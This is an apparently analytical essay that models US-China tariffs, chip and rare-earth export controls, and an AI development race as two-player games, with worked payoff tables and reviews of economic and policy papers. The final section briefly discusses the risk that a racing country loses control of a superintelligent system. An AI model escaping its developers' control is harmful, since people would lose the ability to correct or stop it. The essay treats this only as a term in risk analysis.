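The people who gain from a tariff can have a much stronger incentive to campaign than the people who lose. Imagine a tariff that costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and brings $300 million to an industry with 10,000 workers. The country loses $200 million. But a household has little reason to campaign over $5, while the industry gains $30,000 per worker, and its owners and workers will remember who voted for the tariff. A politician who wants to be re-elected may support it even while understanding that the country loses.

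Another kind of political gain doesn't depend on any industry. Asia Times describes looking tough on China as a major electoral asset in Washington. This gain raises both T and P, because the president gets it whether or not China retaliates. If it is large enough, P rises above R and the dilemma becomes deadlock. Even a small electoral gain might be enough in the model's tariff war, where the loss is less than $3 per person. The loss from the January 2026 tariffs is much larger, at $159 billion, or about $470 per American.

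### How a prisoner's dilemma can survive politics

In *An Economic Theory of GATT* (1999), a paper on the agreement that preceded the WTO, the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger showed that a government that wants tariffs for its own political reasons can still be in a prisoner's dilemma and gain from an agreement to give them up. Goldberg, writing in Project Syndicate in March 2025, summarizes the paper as showing that trade agreements exist to solve a prisoner's dilemma among large economies.

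Bagwell and Staiger let each government care about domestic prices for any political reason, and assume that it also cares about its terms of trade. A government acting alone raises its tariff until a further small increase would bring it no benefit. At that point, a small cut does it almost no harm, but raises the price that the other country's exporters receive, which the other government values. If both governments make a small cut, each gains more than it loses.

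In the tariff example with two identical countries, each imports 100 units at $100, with the same supply and demand as before. This version adds factories in each country that make another 100 units, whatever the price. A tariff raises the price of those units too, which moves money from consumers to factory owners without changing national income. But each government counts every extra dollar the factories earn as $1.25, so its best tariff rises from about 21 to about 37 percent. It prefers that rate whatever the other government does.

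If defecting means the 37 percent tariff, the payoffs depend on what cooperating means:

| Payoff | Cooperating means no tariff | Cooperating means an 18 percent tariff |
|---|---|---|
| T | 753 | 334 |
| R | 0 | 161 |
| P | 24 | 24 |
| S | −729 | −149 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |

These governments would reject free trade but agree to halve their tariffs. An observer who checked only whether they would accept free trade would wrongly conclude that they had no common interest. This gives some reason to look for a US-China dilemma in the choice between high and moderate tariffs, over which the two governments have negotiated, rather than in the choice between tariffs and free trade.

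The result depends on the terms of trade, because in Bagwell and Staiger's model a tariff affects the other country only through the price its exporters receive. If buyers at home paid the whole tariff, that price wouldn't change. Each government could then set the tariff it preferred without hurting the other, and there would be no dilemma for an agreement to solve. American buyers paid about 90 percent of the tariffs of 2018–19 and 2025, so the dilemma that remains once domestic politics is included is probably small, unless tariffs also raise American wages relative to foreign ones.

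A tariff war is still costly for the world when governments have political motives. In a 2019 draft, Lashkaripour included political pressures and existing market distortions among the factors that affect the cost, and estimated that a full global tariff war would have reduced world GDP by $1.5 trillion in 2014.

### What the tariffs of 2018 reveal

The correlation between actual and welfare-maximising tariff increases was slightly negative for the United States (−0.09) and weakly positive for China (0.29). Pujolas and Rossbach take this to suggest that the United States was willing to lose income for political gains, and that China's response was closer to economically neutral.

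The correlations don't support so strong a conclusion. With only 22 sectors, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.4 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so neither figure differs clearly from zero. A tariff pattern unrelated to welfare could also have several explanations, including security, bargaining and carelessness.

Other studies that Pujolas and Rossbach cite give better evidence that politics influenced the tariffs, because they compare the tariffs with something other than welfare. Fetzer and Schwarz found that China aimed its retaliation at political targets, while the European Union put more weight on limiting its own losses. Kim and Margalit argue that China tried to do as much electoral damage to Trump as it could. If so, China's payoff included a term for American elections, which neither national income nor k captures. China may have been willing to accept a loss for the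 chance of facing a different president.

### Hamada's objection

In *More than a trade war* (The Jordan Times, 2019), Koichi Hamada, a Yale economist who was advising Japan's prime minister at the time, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is tidy but doesn't explain the trade war. He drew instead on the Greek historian Thucydides, who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Athens' growth and the fear it caused in Sparta. In Hamada's account, China is the rising power with a sense of entitlement, and the United States is the established power determined to defend its position. Project Syndicate, which also published the piece, claimed in its introduction that fear of a rising China drives Trump's trade war at least as much as economic reasoning does.

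Hamada also doubted that governments act in their people's interests, because elected leaders can persuade enough voters to support policies that hurt them. He gave Brexit as an example.

The comparison with Thucydides has spread since then. Xi warned Trump about the "Thucydides trap" in May 2026. Many scholars of ancient Greece dispute the way people now use the term, according to a University of Queensland article (2026). Hamada's point doesn't depend on that historical dispute, because a government can fear a rising rival whether or not Sparta did.

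His own examples, however, allow for ordinary calculation. He thought a stock market crash before the 2020 election might force Trump to back down. A leader who gives way when the losses become large enough is weighing anxiety against income, and k measures that tradeoff.

Seven years later, Hamada described the same conflict with the model he had rejected. In *Trump Is No Game Theorist* (Nepal News, 2026), the United States raises its tariffs to gain at China's expense, China does the same, and both end up worse off, which is "reminiscent of the 'prisoner's dilemma'". Both articles can be right if the first describes why Washington wanted to defect and the second describes what happened when it did. But they need different payoffs, because the second assumes that both governments prefer mutual low tariffs to mutual high tariffs, and a government frightened enough of its rival would not.

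### Payoffs that explain anything

A defender of the model can reply to Hamada that fear belongs in the payoffs, since game theory doesn't require players to want money. If Washington fears China's rise, the analyst should raise k and solve the game again.

The reply is correct, but it can make the model impossible to refute. Someone can infer from the tariffs of January 2026 that the American k is above 0.61, and then use that value to explain the same tariffs. If Washington had gone back to the tariffs of 2016, the same person would have inferred that k was below 0.61. The model would have fitted either outcome without predicting it. Lieshout makes the general point that utilities are postulated and in themselves "empty of empirical content".

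Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, criticises the whole debate over relative gains because the two camps argue over what to assume about states' preferences, which no observation of behaviour can settle. Following Powell, he treats how much a state cares about relative gains as something to explain, since it depends on how secure the state is. He goes further and argues that all gains are relative, because states are always dividing something. This is less convincing for tariffs, because when both countries impose them, some trade disappears and nobody receives what is lost.

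So the reply to Hamada saves the model only if analysts can determine the payoffs without looking at the tariffs they want to explain. Powell's account offers one way to do this, because it predicts higher barriers on goods with military uses, and analysts can classify the goods before looking at the tariffs.

Tariffs on other countries provide a second check on the rivalry explanation. Goldberg wrote in 2025 that Washington faced retaliation from China, Canada and the European Union at once, and fear of China can't explain American tariffs on Canada or the EU. At most, rivalry explains why tariffs on China were higher than those on allies. The tariff level common to both needs another explanation, such as domestic politics or a wish for revenue.

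Experiments can measure rivalry separately from any trade policy. In *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025), players chose repeatedly between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival while their economic prospects improved, stayed constant or declined. Conflict was most common when prospects declined and least common when they improved. A model that included psychological costs and reciprocity could explain the differences, and a survey about US-China relations supported the findings. Players in a laboratory aren't governments, and the experiment doesn't provide a value of k for Washington or Beijing. But it suggests that a fixed k is too simple, because people's willingness to fight a rival changes with their economic expectations.

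Researchers can use voting records to check political payoffs in a similar way. If China chose its targets to hurt Trump, its tariffs should have fallen more heavily on places that mattered to his re-election, and researchers can identify those places from election results alone. A poor match between the tariffs and those places would have counted against this explanation.

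## Filling in the payoffs for controls on chips and rare earths

A government has more reason to care about a rival's gains when the goods have military uses, and advanced chips and rare earths both do. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), American officials wanted to cut off China's access to the chips used for its military modernization and surveillance. In 2023, China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. It later added graphite and several rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets.

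### How an export control differs from a tariff

A tariff can raise national income because the government collects revenue and foreign sellers may lower their prices. An export ban does neither. If the United States bars the American chip company Nvidia from selling a processor to Chinese customers, Nvidia loses the sales and the government collects nothing. A government that only limits exports can sometimes raise the price of what it still sells, but a ban leaves nothing to sell. If only income counts, T is therefore normally below R, and a ban makes sense only if the government values depriving its rival of the product.

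American policy on one chip, Nvidia's H200, was an exception. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price, it brought in about $600 million. The government would lose this revenue if it withheld the chips, which made withholding less attractive.

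### What each side can withhold

A control only hurts a rival that can't easily buy the same thing elsewhere. *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) describes where each country has this power. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, make nearly all the software that engineers use to design modern chips. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Since every modern chip depends on American software or tools at some stage, the United States can restrict sales by factories in Taiwan or South Korea too.

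China mines more than 60 percent of the world's rare earths and processes 90 percent. It can therefore restrict world supply at its own border, even of rare earths mined in other countries.

In the simplest game, the United States cooperates by selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools or defects by withholding them, and China has the same choice with rare earths.

### The quantities that fix the ranking

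The American ranking depends mainly on four quantities:

- d is the value to the United States of slowing China down.
- a is the cost of speeding up China's development of its own substitutes.
- m is the cost of the sales that American companies lose.
- h is the damage to the United States if China withholds rare earths.

Let R be 0. If only the United States withholds, its payoff is T = n, where n = d − a − m is the net gain from the control. If only China withholds, the American payoff is S = −h. If both withhold and the effects add up, the American payoff is P = n − h.

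If n is negative, the United States is better off selling no matter what China does, so it has the payoffs of a harmony game. If n is positive, it is better off withholding no matter what China does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if h is larger than n, because the United States would rather have both sides sell than both withhold, and deadlock if h is smaller.

Two countries that can halt each other's industries are not necessarily in a game of chicken, though people often assume they are. If China is going to withhold rare earths anyway, the United States suffers h whether or not it sells chips, so even a large h gives it no reason to give way. Chicken requires some extra damage, e, that occurs only when both withhold. This could happen if each side keeps extending its controls to more goods until factories in both countries stop. Then P = n − h − e, and the game is chicken if n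 is positive but smaller than e.

Here are invented numbers for four sets of beliefs that an American official might hold:

| | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of slowing China (d) | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cost of speeding up substitutes (a) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Lost sales (m) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Damage from China's controls (h) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra damage if both withhold (e) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
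| T | 7 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 3 | −2 | −7 | −7 |
| S | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The columns for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in e, the extra damage. Limited controls probably cause little extra damage and complete embargoes probably cause a lot, so the same two governments could face a prisoner's dilemma over limited controls and chicken over embargoes.

### How far the controls slow China

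Supporters of controls can point to China's continued dependence on foreign technology. Natalucci and Rebucci, citing analysts' public assessments, put China 5–10 years away from making its own chip-design software or the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits. Steinfeld (2025) judges that the controls appear to have significantly affected the Chinese chip industry. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says the chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Chinese AI companies, though the Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

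None of this measures d directly. American companies already led before 2022, so their lead today doesn't show how much the controls added. Chinese companies can also get chips despite the controls. American licences have let some buy the H200 legally, and investigators are looking into one firm over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

The controls also affect only some of what a government might want to prevent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

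### How much the controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that export controls often unintentionally boost China's self-reliance and research, which makes the controls' long-term effect doubtful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects several similar arguments. The Brookings Institution argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by making engineers learn to use limited computing power more efficiently. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch (2024) argue that Chinese companies respond by designing American parts out of their products, so the controls restrict them less over time.

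The Chinese government has acted as if home-made chips matter more than American ones. When the United States licensed more Chinese buyers of the H200 in 2026, deliveries remained negligible, and officials in both capitals scrutinised them (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August, China let in a limited number under its own import licences. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent have to keep most of their allowance of up to 100,000 chips each outside the mainland, and that home-made chips already dominated the Chinese market by then.

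This is evidence that Chinese substitutes are spreading, but *a* should include only the progress that American controls caused. China adopted "Made in China 2025", which aimed for self-reliance, seven years before the controls of October 2022, so some of the new Chinese chips would exist without them.

A control that speeds up Chinese substitutes can still be worthwhile if they don't arrive too soon. Suppose that China could make its own advanced chips in 10 years if it kept buying American ones. Each year that the control holds China back adds 3 to the American payoff, but lost sales subtract 1. Each year of Chinese dependence that the United States gives up subtracts 4. If the control brings Chinese independence forward to year 7, the United States gains 7 × 2 = 14 and loses 3 × 4 = 12. If the control brings it forward to year 5, the United States gains 10 and loses 20. The earlier date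 changes n for the United States from positive to negative, and its payoffs from those of a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock to those of a harmony game.

An official who thinks the next few years will decide who leads in AI will value those years far more than later ones, and so should accept a larger a than an official who expects a long competition. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of the controls is about whether the next few years will be decisive.

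### The cost of lost sales

Lost sales are the easiest quantity to measure. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200-family chips to China and had no plans to resume. Its interim chief executive didn't explain why. At the previous quarter's rate, Nvidia would lose about $9.6 billion in sales a year. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a restriction that cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter, or about $32 billion a year at the same pace. These amounts are about 0.03 and 0.1 percent of American GDP.

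They overstate m in one way, because Nvidia saves the cost of making the chips and may sell others instead. They could understate it if companies use profits from China for research, since China makes up a third to a half of world chip demand. But a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms. The study predates the restrictions of 2025 and 2026, so it can't rule out a later effect.

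The sales also disappear from the American payoff if China refuses to buy, a move the game doesn't include. When Beijing itself rations H200 imports, an American ban costs Nvidia little and denies China little, so both m and d shrink.

### The damage from withholding rare earths

China showed that it could cause real damage in April 2025, when it responded to American tariffs by imposing licensing requirements on seven rare earths. American manufacturers still faced supply disruptions in August. Natalucci and Rebucci consider the defence industry the most exposed, since American military systems depend on rare earth magnets that no domestic producer can replace soon. They expect meaningful independence in processing to take at least five years, even if investment goes well.

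Supporters of chip controls reply that this damage is temporary. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that the United States can replace Chinese rare earths more easily than China can replace American chip technology. New projects could greatly reduce China's advantage if they reach full capacity by the early 2030s, and American, Australian and G7 programmes are already pooling stockpiles and financing. If h falls below n before China learns to make its own chips, an American government that was in a prisoner's dilemma will be in deadlock instead, with no reason to bargain. China can foresee this, so it has a reason to bargain while its controls still hurt the United States.

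Natalucci and Rebucci argue that mutual vulnerability now restrains both governments, much as in the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. They tested this partly by counting how often companies mentioned export restrictions on earnings calls. American restrictions dominated these mentions from 2019 to late 2024, but by the end of 2025 the gap between American and Chinese restrictions had fallen to single-digit percentage points. This is good evidence that companies take China's controls seriously, so h is large. But companies would worry just as much in a prisoner's dilemma, so the counts are little help in estimating e, the extra damage that distinguishes chicken.

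### What China gains by withholding

China's payoffs have the same parts. Withholding rare earths slows American arms production, but it also costs Chinese companies sales and encourages other countries to open mines and refineries. If the harm to China outweighs the benefit, China does worse by withholding rare earths from a country that keeps selling it chips, so R is above T.

China may still gain by withholding in reply, because its controls can win concessions. During the talks of mid-2025, the United States eased its restrictions on chip-design software and approved some Nvidia and AMD chips for China. The talks also covered tariffs, and Nvidia's chief executive was lobbying for the chip sales, so China's rare-earth controls may not be the only reason. Suppose that withholding costs China 1, that American controls cost it 6, and that a reply in kind brings concessions worth 3. Then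 R = 0, T = −1, P = −4 and S = −6. With these payoffs, China is in a stag hunt and restricts rare earths only because the United States restricts chips.

The package of October 9, 2025 fits this pattern. China announced broad new controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials ten days after the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman presented the measures partly as a response to that extension (Mayer Brown, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials*, 2025).

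### The draft controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Twenty-three relate to AI, 12 to solar power and 5 to biomedicine. Fourteen would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

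The prohibited AI technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents used for defence or core government work. The restricted ones include methods of designing AI chips with stacked components. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, AsiaOne reports, and the rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The public could comment until November 15, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft came out.

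If the draft was retaliation, China restricted these technologies in response to a US restriction, which requires only that P > S. If it was denial, China would restrict them even if the United States kept its own technology open, which means that T > R.

Denial fits the draft better. It had no obvious American trigger and followed Xi's visit to the United States, after which the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The ministry called it a regular revision that targets no country. Choosing solar power makes sense for a government protecting a lead, because Chinese companies lead the world in it. The previous revision, in July 2025, added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. In its translation of the list, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies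 Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the Georgetown University research centre CSET took this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in those technologies. A government looking mainly to hurt the United States would more likely choose goods that American factories can't replace, such as magnets.

Two facts complicate this reading. American chip controls were in force throughout, so Chinese officials can describe any new control as a reply to them. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of economics and trade, made a version of this argument to Global Times, complaining of countries that restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. The ministry also said it wanted to keep people from misusing AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, a reason unrelated to rivalry.

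If denial is the main motive, American restraint on chips wouldn't be enough to make China drop its rare earth controls. China could be in a stag hunt over rare earths and in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock over AI technology at the same time. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute warned that the United States might retaliate with its own restrictions.

### A game in which the United States moves first

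*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the Journal of Chinese Political Science, models the Biden administration's chip controls as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing that move. The United States moves first by choosing how strict to make its controls. The article considers both a simple choice between lenient and strict controls and a continuous scale, since governments can adjust their policies by degrees. It concludes that the United States can use its advantage in semiconductors to force difficult tradeoffs on China.

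Moving first can change the outcome, but how it does so depends on China's ranking. Take an American government with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in the table above (T = 2, R = 0, P = −2, S = −4), and let China reply after seeing its move:

| China's ranking | China's reply if the US sells | China's reply if the US withholds | Best US move | US payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Withholds | Withholds | Withhold | −2 |
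| Stag hunt | Sells | Withholds | Sell | 0 |
| Chicken | Withholds | Sells | Withhold | 2 |
| Harmony game | Sells | Sells | Withhold | 2 |

If China has stag hunt payoffs, the United States does best to keep selling when it moves first, although it would withhold if both had to move at once. This is the clearest way mutual vulnerability can restrain a government. China's threat to withhold in return works because China would carry it out only if the United States withheld first.

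A model of this kind couldn't have shown that moving first hurts the United States, whatever the facts about chips. A first mover can always make the move it would have made in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and if the other side has a single best reply, the first mover gets the same payoff as in that equilibrium. The model also can't establish that the United States has the advantage, because it assumes this, and it can't describe disputes in which China acts first.

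### Two players who learn by trial and error

In *When the chips are down* (2023), the political scientist Dwayne Woods simulates the chip dispute with a form of Q-learning, a method from AI research. Each simulated government keeps a score for every move in every situation. After each round, it adjusts the score of the move it made:

new score = old score + η × (reward + δ × best score in the next situation − old score)

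Here η sets how quickly the player learns and δ is a discount factor. The players don't know each other's strategies, but over many rounds they learn which moves tend to bring higher payoffs. Woods uses the results to explore how the two countries' chip policies might develop. He concludes that the rivalry risks undermining multilateral institutions and splitting the world's technology into separate systems.

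This method has the advantage of not assuming that governments can work out an equilibrium in advance. But all of Woods's data are simulated, and the modeller has to supply the rewards. Two simple learners that ignore past moves will usually learn to defect if their rewards form a prisoner's dilemma and to cooperate if they form a harmony game. The simulation can show what behaviour given rewards lead to, but not whether Washington or Beijing has those rewards. The two governments have also had only a few rounds of chip controls since 2022, far fewer than such a learner usually needs.

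### Weaponised interdependence and the prisoner's dilemma

In *Strategic Implications of the US-China Semiconductor Rivalry* (Discover Global Society, 2024), Manal Hamdani and Ismail Belfencha apply the prisoner's dilemma together with the theory of weaponised interdependence. That theory, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, holds that a state controlling a central point in a global network can use it to coerce others. Hamdani and Belfencha use American chips and Chinese rare earths as their two examples. They conclude that the conflict has hurt both countries, but that China's progress in making 7-nanometre chips and its supply of rare earths give it "a stronger hand".

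If the losses on both sides account for everything the two governments care about, they show that R is above P, which rules out deadlock. But R is also above P in chicken, the stag hunt and the harmony game in the table of American beliefs. To show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, Hamdani and Belfencha would also need evidence that T is above R and P is above S for each country.

Having more leverage than the rival also makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because each side withholds no matter what the other does. Leverage matters in chicken and in repeated play, where a threat to withhold later can change what the rival does now.

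## Filling in the payoffs for a race to build advanced AI

The United States withholds chips from China partly to stay ahead in AI. Some people expect that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced system will gain a lasting economic and military lead. Cooperating means holding back, and defecting means racing by putting speed ahead of safety. The payoffs also need a new term for the risk that the winner loses control of what it builds.

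Most of the models concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all work that matters to an economy or an army, or superintelligence, which would far outperform people at nearly everything. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model in which competing teams skimp on safety. In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote about the role of cooperation in responsible AI development.

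### One matrix, four games

An experiment with ordinary people shows most clearly how the risk changes the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online, and each ran a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half.

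Players also earned points each round. Two Safe players got 1 each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. So T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, an ordering known as deadlock.

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 each in a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk that losers didn't face. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of p if the winner had always chosen Unsafe.

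Suppose each player picks one move and sticks to it for nine rounds. Two Safe players tie, and each gets R = 50 + 9 = 59. If a Safe player faces an Unsafe one, the Safe player gets S = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 and the Unsafe player gets T = 121.6 × (1 − p). Two Unsafe players get P = 68 × (1 − p) each.

| Payoff | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 109.4 | 85.1 | 48.6 | 6.1 |
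| R | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| P | 61.2 | 47.6 | 27.2 | 3.4 |
| S | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony game |

Raising the risk p lowers T and P, the two payoffs for racing, and leaves R and S unchanged. When p is above about 0.13, mutual safety has a higher payoff than mutual racing, and deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 0.52, a player no longer gains by racing against a Safe player, and above about 0.92, it no longer gains by racing even against another racer.

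### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the race with the maximum risk, p, set at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and 340 people finished it. For players who stick to one move, these settings produce one deadlock and two stag hunts. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at 0.1 and 56 percent of the time at both higher levels. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 0.9 than at 0.6. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race.

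The opponent's last move did. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high.

Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, and Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that fear of falling behind encourages unsafe development. Their regressions support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The researchers did not preregister any of these tests, and the prize was only £2.

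If players can switch moves during the race, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. An opponent who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and wins with hardly any risk. When p is 0.9, a player who faces a racer benefits from staying half a step behind and letting the racer take the risk, but only because a setback never affects the loser.

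### When the catastrophe hits both countries

Most models of the US-China race assume that a catastrophe would hit both countries, whoever caused it. In the experiment's matrix, a shared setback would also lower S, to 5.4 × (1 − p). Holding back would then no longer protect a country whose rival is racing, so P would stay above S however large the risk became, and the game would never become a harmony game.

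Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, make this assumption. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c that stands for the risk of catastrophe. The payoffs are:

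- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = (A + B)/2
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

If being first is worth more than being second, R is always above P and P above S, so which game it is depends only on whether T is above R. It is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c and a stag hunt if smaller.

Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the dividing line is at c = 2. The last two columns drop one of RAND's assumptions and let the cost rise when both countries race:

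| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if one races | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost if both race | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| T | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| S | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Abraham and colleagues find that the race becomes a game of chicken or harmony only if holding back makes a country more likely to finish first, which would be odd in a race. A risk that grows with the number of racers seems a more natural way to get both games, and they list it as a possible extension.

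*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a country that raced wins, and none if a country that paused wins. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm a catastrophe does to each country. The payoff for a safe loss can vary, and in the harshest case it is 0. In that case, if the two countries are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about who will win, the paper's formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6, a stag hunt up to about 8.9 and a harmony game above that.

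Pausing can be the better reply to a racer because the pausing country might still win. If both race, the winner is certain to be a racer and the risk is 15 percent. If one pauses, it still has about an 18 percent chance of winning, which cuts the risk for both countries to about 12 percent. When a catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more than better odds of winning. More uncertainty about the race also favors pausing. When Roussel and colleagues double it, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

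A lead can give the two countries different best moves. If C is 2 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both choose the same move, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion.

In both of these models, somebody may still win if neither country races. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, by contrast assumes that nobody builds superintelligence if neither races. R is then the status quo, and racing alone is a gamble between winning and doom. If doom is d times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt when the chance of doom is above 1/(1 + d). That threshold is 50 percent when doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent when it is nine times as bad and 1 percent when it is 99 times as bad.

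At a 15 percent risk, the game becomes a stag hunt once doom is 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in Roussel and colleagues' model. Their threshold is lower mainly because R, the payoff for mutual restraint, is higher in their model, where it includes an even chance of a safe win.

The post's formula doesn't include the harm of losing to the rival. That harm lowers S, the payoff for holding back alone, but it doesn't affect whether a country should race against a rival that is holding back. It affects that choice in RAND's model only because the two countries there still compete when neither accelerates.

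### The case for racing

People who favour racing usually doubt that the other side will hold back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

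Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this doubt into a formal argument that even an enormous catastrophe won't deter a race. Suppose a rival is certain to race, winning is worth 10, and there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. A country that also races has half a chance of winning, so it expects 5 − 10 = −5. If it holds back, it expects −10. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the figures would be −95 and −100. Racing is better by 5 in both cases, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whether or not the country races. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players race at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

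Tan's result is the inequality P > S, which also holds in a stag hunt. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have yet to choose, while Tan assumes that the race has begun and that the rival will accelerate by default. If Tan's assumption is right, R is no longer available, so its size doesn't matter.

For the size of the catastrophe to cancel out, one country racing must also be exactly as dangerous as two. If holding back while the other country races cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent, a country's expected loss would fall by 1 if the catastrophe meant a loss of 100, and by 10 if it meant a loss of 1,000. In the second case, the country would do better to hold back.

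Companies may have similar incentives. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing from its advocates' own assumption that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of something that can defeat any army would be disastrous, and even if control held, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. They conclude that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so the game is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*,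 add that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. If they are right, racing is partly responsible for Tan's default.

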